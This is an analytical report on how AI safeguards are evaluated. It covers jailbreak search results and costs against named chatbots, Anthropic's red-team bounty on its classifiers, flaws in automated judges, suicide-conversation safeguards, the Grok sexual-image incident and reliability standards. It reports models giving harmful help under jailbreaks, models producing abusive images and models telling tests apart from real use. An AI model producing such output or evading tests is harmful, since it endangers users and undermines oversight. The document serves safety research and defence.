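| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
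| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of queries needed to check a combination and by the number of combinations an attacker would expect to try, then corrected for near-duplicate combinations.

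For an attacker who screens cheaply before checking thoroughly, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an attacker who checks every combination thoroughly, it is $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost therefore depends heavily on how the attacker spends, but the order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried.

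These prices exclude the attacker's labour and assume access to FAR.AI's tools. They are also averages, and in a random search of this kind, roughly one attacker in ten succeeds after spending a tenth of the average or less.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, which fits the UK institute's observation that developers defend biology best. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A buyer therefore could not have relied on Grok 4.3's results to judge Grok 4.5.

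Timm and colleagues used their tests to set a pass mark, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably extracts usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet it. The standard is deliberately low. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use, and the team says that doing so doesn't make a model secure.

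The 75% threshold lowers the bar for the safeguards further. A jailbreak that worked on 53 of the 72 requests wouldn't count as universal, but it would be enough for someone who wanted only one answer.

### What a safe's rating specifies

Safe makers have an established way to rate products that any expert can eventually break into. *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), better known as UL 687, is a standard from UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories), an American testing and standards organisation. It sorts safes into classes by the attack they withstand. The number in a class such as TL-30 is the net working time in minutes for which the safe must resist attack with tools, according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store. The highest class in UL's (2009) list is TXTL-60X6, for a safe whose door and body withstand tools, torches and explosives for an hour.

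The rating is useful because it fixes the conditions of the attack. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack a TL-30 safe with a set list of tools. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. The clock counts only working time, which is usually a fraction of the time a real break-in takes.

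| | TL-30 safe | FAR.AI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Two testers | A program, and one expert's list | Paid volunteers | In-house experts |
| Success | Door open or a hole of six square inches | 75% of 72 requests in a domain | All eight questions, in at least half the detail of an undefended model | A high rate of compliance, with near-normal accuracy |
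| Result | A class, based on minutes | Number found and dollars | Number found and hours | Hours |

No one can convert the last three columns into each other. A company choosing between two chatbots can't tell whether safeguards that took a government expert seven hours to evade are stronger or weaker than safeguards that took $278 of automated search. Developers and testers could remove much of this difficulty by agreeing on one definition of success and a few classes of attacker, each with a stated level of skill, set of tools and budget. They could then report results the way safes are rated, by how long a product withstood a given class of attacker. Insurers sometimes require a TL-rated safe before they will cover valuable contents, which they can do because the rating means the same thing for every manufacturer.

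Even with agreed test conditions, a jailbreak would be much easier to repeat than a burglary. A burglar who opens a TL-30 safe in 40 minutes needs about 40 minutes for the next one, but a jailbreak that took seven hours to find can be reused in seconds, on every copy of the model at once. However, the developer of a hosted model can repair every copy overnight, while a safe-maker can't reinforce doors it has already sold.

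An owner also chooses a safe's rating based on how quickly the police will respond to an alarm, because 30 minutes of resistance is enough if they arrive in 15. The equivalent response time for a chatbot would be the time between the first successful use of a jailbreak and its detection or repair. The UK institute mentions faster repair as one reason safeguards have improved but gives no repair times, so the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak can't be compared with the time needed to fix it.

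### Who decides that an attack worked

It is harder to judge whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded than to measure a hole in a safe door. A chatbot's answer may begin with a refusal and end with instructions, or sound helpful and contain nothing of use. There are also too many answers for people to read. The first stage of FAR.AI's tests alone called for about 240,000 answers from four models. Testers therefore use automated judges, usually language models, for most of this work.

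*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two collections of answers that people had already labelled. The harder collection contains 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and human labellers counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Mu's percentages imply that it flagged 77 answers as successes, of which 10 were wrong, and missed 6 real ones. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, flagged 85, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18.

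The attack success rate would be 26% according to JailbreakBench's judge, compared with 22% according to the human labels. The totals are fairly close only because many of the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out, which wouldn't happen with a well-defended model. If 10 of 10,000 attacks succeeded and the judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed ones, as JADES did on this collection, it would report about 390 false successes along with the real ones. When a strong safeguard is tested, people therefore need to read every success the judge reports.

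Mu worked alone and ranked the six judges on only two moderately sized English collections. JADES and one of the collections come from the same team, though JADES also did best on the other collection. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so their scores may differ from those of the versions other researchers use.

MLCommons checked its own judge against 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to avoid misses, which tends to produce false alarms. They advise against treating the benchmark's percentages as precise.

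A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even if every answer were safe. The benchmark reported only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without, so the judge must have behaved quite differently on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled set contains more borderline cases. Its error rate on the benchmark is unknown, and so is how much of the 7.57-point rise under attack comes from judge error. Comparing systems with the same judge removes some of this error, but not the part that varies with the style of the answers.

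FAR.AI's judge errs in the opposite direction. On 600 answers that team members labelled by hand, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the successes. In biology, it missed a third of them. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They probably aren't spread evenly, since Grok 4.3 did have universal jailbreaks in biology, and a judge is more likely to miss a vague answer than a detailed one. Still, the misses weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 has no universal jailbreaks in biology.

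The judge's miss rate on the strongest models is harder to estimate because the hand-labelled sample included no real successes from them. Labellers first marked five answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as successes, though the judge had rejected them. Reviewers then reread the answers without knowing the earlier verdicts and reversed all five labels. Timm and colleagues argue that missed successes don't affect the comparison between models, which is plausible given the large gap, but the best two models may still have had some successes that the judge missed.

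None of these judges can reliably tell whether a detailed answer is correct, and a jailbreak can make a model less competent as well as more compliant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 using difficult but harmless science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues, who didn't check the accuracy of the answers they collected, cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. Consistent with this, the UK institute found that its jailbreaks extracted information of near-normal accuracy.

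### When nobody finds a jailbreak

Of the published searches for ways around safeguards that found almost none, Anthropic's is the most extensive. Cunningham and colleagues tested successive versions of the company's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The latest version combines a separate classifier with probes inside the model. Through a programme that pays for successful attacks, Anthropic invited outside red-teamers to find a single method that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions.

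An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an undefended model would give. It counted as universal only if it did so for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
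| Two classifiers, the cheaper one screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The final version had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt of the four, but it also faced the fewest attempts. If the previous generation had gone through a test of that length, and red-teamers had broken it at the same rate as before, they would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of finding none. At its earlier rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, the previous generation would have had a 12% chance of showing no more than one.

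These figures are rough, because attempts vary in quality and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds. They still show that the zero in the bottom row is weak evidence of progress by itself. The steady fall in the rate across four versions is better evidence, though each of the later rates is based on five finds or fewer.

Red-teamers in the programme made 569,000 attempts on the two-classifier version without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools. The programme therefore showed only that its own participants couldn't break the system in the time they chose to spend on it, while a more skilled or better-equipped group could.

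FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need the same caution, because some untested combinations may work. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible combinations do. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work and still be consistent with the result. The expert's 500 combinations also failed, which makes a number that high unlikely but doesn't rule out a few.

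Because the search found nothing, the team calculated that an attacker using its method should expect to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This minimum is the same for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it can't be used to determine whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

The tests also leave out attackers who adapt. Every combination was fixed in advance and did not change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because running them on so many combinations would have required too many resources, though they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. MLCommons also excluded them. Determined attackers try again mainly because they can learn from failure, so both tests omit the attackers against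 whom strong safeguards matter most.

The zeros do support a comparison between models. The same 500 combinations produced 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5, a gap that neither luck nor a lenient judge could plausibly explain. The zeros also suggest that attackers who rely only on publicly known techniques would probably fail against the two stronger models, though, as Timm and colleagues point out, they could turn to a weaker one.

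Even that claim covers only the versions FAR.AI tested and the techniques known at the time. Any new technique, or any change to the model or its filters, calls for another test. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear.

A search that finds no way around a safeguard also means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic ran the final version of its classifiers on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting them block anything. They would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described a year earlier. Timm and colleagues scored the models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question could rank first on their leaderboard.

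## Effect on harm in actual use

A safeguard can withstand test prompts and expert attackers and still prevent very little harm, for instance if people whose requests it blocks get what they want from another chatbot. Medical researchers call these two kinds of success efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is how well a treatment works under test conditions, with carefully chosen patients who take every dose. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use, where patients skip doses and combine drugs. A vaccine that needs deep freezing can have excellent efficacy but poor effectiveness in a region without reliable electricity.

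Miss rates, attack success rates and the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak all measure efficacy. The effectiveness of a safeguard is a difference between two amounts of harm:

effectiveness = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

An estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents has to include harm done with other tools. Suppose 100 people a month would use a certain chatbot to make a sexual image of someone they know, and a new filter stops 80 of them. If 50 of those 80 then make the image with an open-weight model, the filter has prevented 30 images, although the developer's logs show 80 blocked requests. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement.

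Researchers cannot observe the same users in the same month both with and without a safeguard. Any estimate of its effectiveness therefore needs a substitute for the missing observation, and some substitutes are much better than others.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, in which chance decides who gets the safeguard | How much harm the safeguard prevents among the people studied | Displacement, unless someone measures it |
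| Before-and-after data | Whether harm fell when the safeguard arrived | Whether something else caused the fall |
| Outside test accounts | Whether the product still gives harmful answers | How often real users ask, and what they do with the answers |
| Developers' counts of blocked requests | Roughly how often the safeguard acts | How many requests got through or went elsewhere |
| Records of harm | That the safeguard sometimes fails | How often it succeeds |

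Counts of blocked requests are weak evidence of reduced harm because they can rise when the filter improves, when more people make harmful requests, or when the filter blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's count of banned accounts has the same problem.

No developer seems to have published a comparison of the strongest kind for a safeguard in use. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of current measures remained uncertain. They attributed this partly to the pace of development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically, while attackers keep changing their methods. They also cited an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

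*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the gap harder to close. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their data private. The report finds many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. It calls current techniques for managing risk "improving but insufficient".

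### Conversations about suicide

When a user mentions suicide, developers want the chatbot to detect distress, withhold dangerous information and point the person towards help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August 2025 version. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that met the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. In actual use, answers that did not meet the guidelines became an estimated 65% less common.

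The 65% figure compares answers in actual use before and after the update, so it is a better measure of effectiveness than the test scores. However, OpenAI doesn't report how often answers fell short before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people affected would differ tenfold. OpenAI also used its own definitions of a good answer both to train the model and to grade it.

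The result also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports another test of the same two versions, in which the score for conversations about self-harm intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%. Failures fell by 47% on that test, compared with 61% on the first. OpenAI warns that neither set of error rates represents ordinary traffic, because it deliberately chose hard cases.

Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, an older model. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. Companies also haven't agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate response would be, according to Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups.

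#### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

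OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm in long conversations. The company gives no starting rate, but it can't have been above 67%, because a 50% increase would then have taken it past 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was 50% or lower. The new test was probably much harder than the old one, since OpenAI built it around risks that become clear only gradually. The earlier 95% was therefore a poor measure of general safety in long conversations.

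Anthropic published more complete figures for its models of 2025, including the scores of an older model for comparison.

| Share of appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations already going badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

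For the bottom row, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback and had each model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of which were poor, and a model tends to stay consistent with what comes before.

The three models look almost equally safe on single messages, and only the longer tests show how often Opus 4.1 failed. These figures describe the models rather than the whole product, because Anthropic ran all the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website. The website also shows a banner with crisis resources when a classifier detects a risk.

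#### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers can test the product by posing as users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated teenage girl who discloses suicidal thoughts to four chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked about her safety straight away. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring her to anyone. On the 20th turn, Grok 4.3 gave a response that the researchers flagged as dangerous. These examples come from a single run, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

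Smaller products seem to do worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed suicidal users to emergency services. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, credits Claude with offering crisis resources when users signal self-harm. The group still advises teenagers against using Claude for emotional support because it often misjudges whether to inform them, listen or refer them elsewhere.

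To make such tests repeatable, researchers have built an open evaluation called VERA-MH, in which language models simulate users with different levels of risk and other models grade the chatbot's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes how human raters checked the method on 90 simulated conversations. Such an evaluation could apply the same test to every developer's product, which the companies' private tests can't do.

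None of these studies, by developers or outsiders, measures whether safeguards reduced harm. An appropriate answer helps only if the person acts on it, and some people would have sought help anyway. Press and court reports on individual deaths can't measure the effect either. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) discusses two people who died by suicide after weeks or months of intensive chatbot use, and cautions that the accounts don't establish causation. Such reports also omit people whom a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend.

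### Sexual images of real people

Outside researchers have better data on the sexual images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced around the start of 2026. Users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds on X between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. To estimate how many were sexual, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images. The Decoder reports that the group's AI-assisted analysis classified 65% of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is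 based on those 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

xAI restricted the tool in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January most users needed a paid subscription to make images with Grok on X, although the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. On 14 January, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people.

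*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, compares images on X before and after the first restrictions. About half of the 20,000 images the group collected from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

The fall is large, and people independent of xAI measured it, which makes it some of the best public evidence that restricting an AI tool can change what people make with it. It is harder to tell which restriction caused the fall. AI Forensics took its second set of measurements on or before the day of X's second announcement, so the subscription requirement, or filters that xAI had already installed without announcing them, probably contributed more than the restrictions in that announcement. Some users may also have stopped because of the public outcry or because they lost interest.

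A lower share on X also doesn't mean that harm fell by the same amount. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app would still produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a mid-January analysis in which the overwhelming majority of the Grok content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Some users may have moved from X to the app or to another company's tool, but nobody has published a count of either group.

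Restricting the tool also did nothing about the images already in circulation. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives the same estimates of 3 million and 23,000. It adds no independent count and can't show how much harm the restrictions prevented.

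The restrictions probably reduced the number of new sexual images on X. The total reduction, after accounting for displacement elsewhere, could be anywhere from slight to large.

### How much harm is there to prevent?

A safeguard can't prevent more harm than the unprotected system would add. For biological weapons, researchers can estimate that limit without waiting for an attack by measuring how much an unprotected chatbot helps people with similar but safe laboratory work.

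In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the chatbots' safety classifiers off.

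Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). At face value, these results show no added successes from the chatbots, so even a perfect classifier would have prevented none in this group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

The result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks after the fact and estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35).

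About 66 of 1,000 similar novices would succeed with the internet alone and 87 with an unfiltered chatbot, according to the model's estimate. A perfect classifier could then prevent at most 21 successes. The interval runs from 20 fewer successes with a chatbot to 89 more, so the trial does not show whether a classifier would be useless or valuable. Participants with chatbots also got further on 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked, which suggests that the chatbots gave partial help.

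The estimate applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. Newer models are more capable, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a novice from any model. The participants also had a stocked laboratory, while a real attacker would need to obtain the materials and equipment. Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove a model's refusal training, so the trial didn't test models without safeguards.

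Adding a third group, whose chatbots had their classifiers on, would make the experiment a direct test of the safeguard. If this group did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with unfiltered chatbots did clearly better, the classifier would have removed the extra danger. The tasks would have to be ones that the classifier flags as dangerous, because otherwise it would not block anything.

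### "No catastrophe has occurred"

As far as anyone has publicly established, nobody has carried out a mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon with a chatbot's help. One could conclude that the safeguards work, but only by assuming that:

1. people attempted such attacks with a chatbot;
2. some of them would have succeeded without the safeguards;
3. the public would have learned of a success and of the chatbot's part in it.

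The first premise has some support, since the Wall Street Journal reported that users have asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes. But asking is easy, and the people who ask include novelists, students and the morbidly curious. Nobody has published an estimate of how many had the intention and means to go further.

Hong's trial weakens the second premise, at least for novices using 2025 models, because most participants failed with or without a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to assess how much material barriers hold back people who want such weapons. If those barriers are high, they could explain the absence of attacks even if safeguards contributed nothing.

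The third premise is partly right. People would notice a mass-casualty attack, but they might not discover that the attacker had used a chatbot, especially one downloaded to the attacker's own computer. The premise is wrong for scattered harms such as scams, because most cases never become public.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first two premises, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success if no safeguard exists. Without safeguards, we would expect 0.4 successful attacks over the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release, and the chance of seeing none would be 67%. If safeguards stopped 90% of the successes, that chance would be 96%. Seeing none is then only 1.4 times as likely with good safeguards as without them, which is weak evidence that safeguards work. With 50 serious attempts a year, the chance of seeing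 no successful attacks would be about 0.005% without safeguards and 37% with them, so seeing none would be strong evidence.

A defender can reply that the safeguards may be why serious attempts are rare. Someone who expects a refusal, a suspended account and a visit from the police may never type the question, and a developer's logs would not record that deterrence. It would also be reckless to wait for a successful attack before accepting that protection is needed.

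A sceptic of hosted safeguards can point to open-weight models, which those safeguards don't cover. If many capable attackers lacked only a compliant chatbot, some of them should have used one of these models by now. The defender's best answer is that open-weight models still trail the leading ones, so the most dangerous help may be available only from hosted systems. But hosted systems with that level of ability have been in use for less time, so their record is even shorter.

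The sceptic's argument is stronger. The absence of an attack is weak evidence about whether safeguards work, especially those on the newest models. Even a small chance of preventing thousands of deaths can still justify keeping them. That justification depends on the harm an attack would do, regardless of how long chatbots have been in use without one.

### A study that developers could run

For more common harms, developers could measure effectiveness with a staggered rollout, in which every group of users eventually gets the new safeguard, in random order. Researchers compare groups that have it with groups still waiting in the same week, so a news story or a change to the model affects both sides of the comparison.

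Measuring deaths would be impractical in a study of suicide safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports about 49,000 deaths by suicide in the United States in 2023, or about 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, a study would need to follow roughly 10 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Developers also don't normally learn which of their users have died.

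Contact with a helpline is a more practical outcome to measure, and closer to real harm than a grade for the chatbot's answer. Suppose 5% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent contact a helpline through the chatbot, and a new safeguard raises that to 6%. A study would need about 8,100 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.15% of weekly users show these signs, as OpenAI estimates, a company could find enough of them in one week from 5.4 million users per group. The study would have to identify them by the same method in both groups. Otherwise, a safeguard that detected more cases would appear to change how many users show these signs. Researchers could then ask those who consent to a follow-up survey whether they got help and how they are.

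A study of sexual images should assign the filter by country rather than by account, because users share working prompts. Twelve countries could receive a new filter in four waves, two weeks apart. Outside researchers would sample public images, as AI Forensics did on X, in all twelve countries and collect reports from victims' hotlines. They would also sample the developer's other apps and competing tools to measure displacement. If images fell by 1,000 a week on the restricted service and rose by 600 elsewhere, the filter would have prevented 400 a week. Images that cross borders would blur the comparison, so the researchers would need to record where each image was made where possible.

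Randomly delaying a safeguard for some users is ethically defensible when its benefit is uncertain and the existing protections stay on, particularly if the developer would have released the update gradually anyway. It would have been indefensible in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexual images of children and xAI could have switched the tool off for everyone.

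## Required reliability and the independence of layers

A developer that ran such a study would know how much harm its safeguard prevents, but would still have to decide whether that is enough. Industries with long safety records decide this before they build anything, by working out how often a protective measure may fail.

### From a hazard to a number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508. Engineers who follow it start with a hazard, such as a chemical tank that could burst from excess pressure. They estimate how often the tank would burst without protection and decide what rate would be tolerable. The protection has to reduce the estimated rate to the tolerable one.

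Suppose the pressure in the tank runs out of control once every five years, and a burst is tolerable at most once every 10,000 years. An automatic relief system can then fail on no more than 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when it is needed, which engineers call demands. IEC 61508 sorts the maximum allowed probability of failure into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Demands per failure |
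|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank's relief system needs SIL 3.

These figures apply to protection that is needed no more than about once a year. For systems needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, from one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. An hourly limit is demanding for a program that makes many decisions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to fail only once in 1,000 hours, a lenient target by aviation standards.

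The failure probabilities also describe hardware, which wears out at random. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. For software, the SIL therefore determines which methods of design, review and testing the developer must use. A moderation classifier would not qualify for a SIL just by having a low enough miss rate in a test.

The SIL bands are still useful for judging scale. WildGuard's miss rate of 10.9%, the lowest among the guards Hu compared, is slightly too high for SIL 1.

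### Who decides what is tolerable

The number in the relief-system example depends mostly on the tolerable frequency, which cannot be calculated and has to be decided by someone with authority. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art.

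In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare how four industries decide how much risk to accept. Both work at the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank.

| Industry | Examples of how regulators express tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years; a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million |
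| Aviation (US) | Critical system failures less than once in a billion flight hours |
| Food | Maximum pesticide residues; acceptable daily intake of a chemical |
| Medicines | Benefits to the patient must outweigh the risks |

A country whose 100 reactors only just met the American limit would expect one core-damage accident a century. Stating the limit lets people object that this is too many, and France sets a stricter limit.

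Some regimes do not rely on a number. British nuclear operators must reduce risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately. Medicines regulators weigh benefit against risk case by case and can revise their decisions as reports of side effects come in. In all four industries, though, a government agency defines what is acceptable, and the company has to prove that its product qualifies.

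AI developers mostly set their own limits. Behrens and Özcan reviewed the safety frameworks that developers had published by October 2024 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used qualitative levels, such as OpenAI's scale from "Low" to "Critical". These levels describe what a model can do, but none gives a tolerable frequency of harm. xAI came closer in August 2025 with a risk framework under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limits the miss rate in a test, but xAI did not derive it from an agreed tolerable level of harm.

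Deriving such a limit would take an estimate of how often the safeguard is needed. The earlier illustration of two serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, gives one successful attack every ten years without safeguards. If society tolerated one in 2,000 years, the safeguards could fail in at most 1 in 200 of the cases where they matter, which is in the SIL 2 band. With 50 attempts a year the limit would be 1 in 5,000, or SIL 3. (Strictly, demands this frequent call for the hourly limits, but a failure rate per attempt is easier to compare with a miss rate.)

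Nobody has published a defensible estimate of the number of attempts, so the required reliability is uncertain by at least a factor of 25. A developer could still publish its assumptions and the resulting limit. Outsiders could then challenge those assumptions, which they can't do if the developer publishes only a label such as "High".

### What a clean test proves

Once a requirement exists, the obvious way to check it is to test the safeguard many times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out any p so large that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening:

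(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 demands therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed for the 1-in-100 target rises to about 474, and if two occur, it rises to about 630.

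A safeguard also needs to be much more reliable than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1 failure in 100 demands, a safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 is twice as reliable as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance.

Existing tests of AI safeguards are small by this measure. MLCommons used 24 requests for each hazard, so a system that answered all 24 safely could still have a failure rate of up to 12%. FAR.AI used 72 requests in each domain, which lowers that limit to 4%. A system that caught all 14 child-exploitation examples in Roblox's test set could still miss almost one in five such cases.

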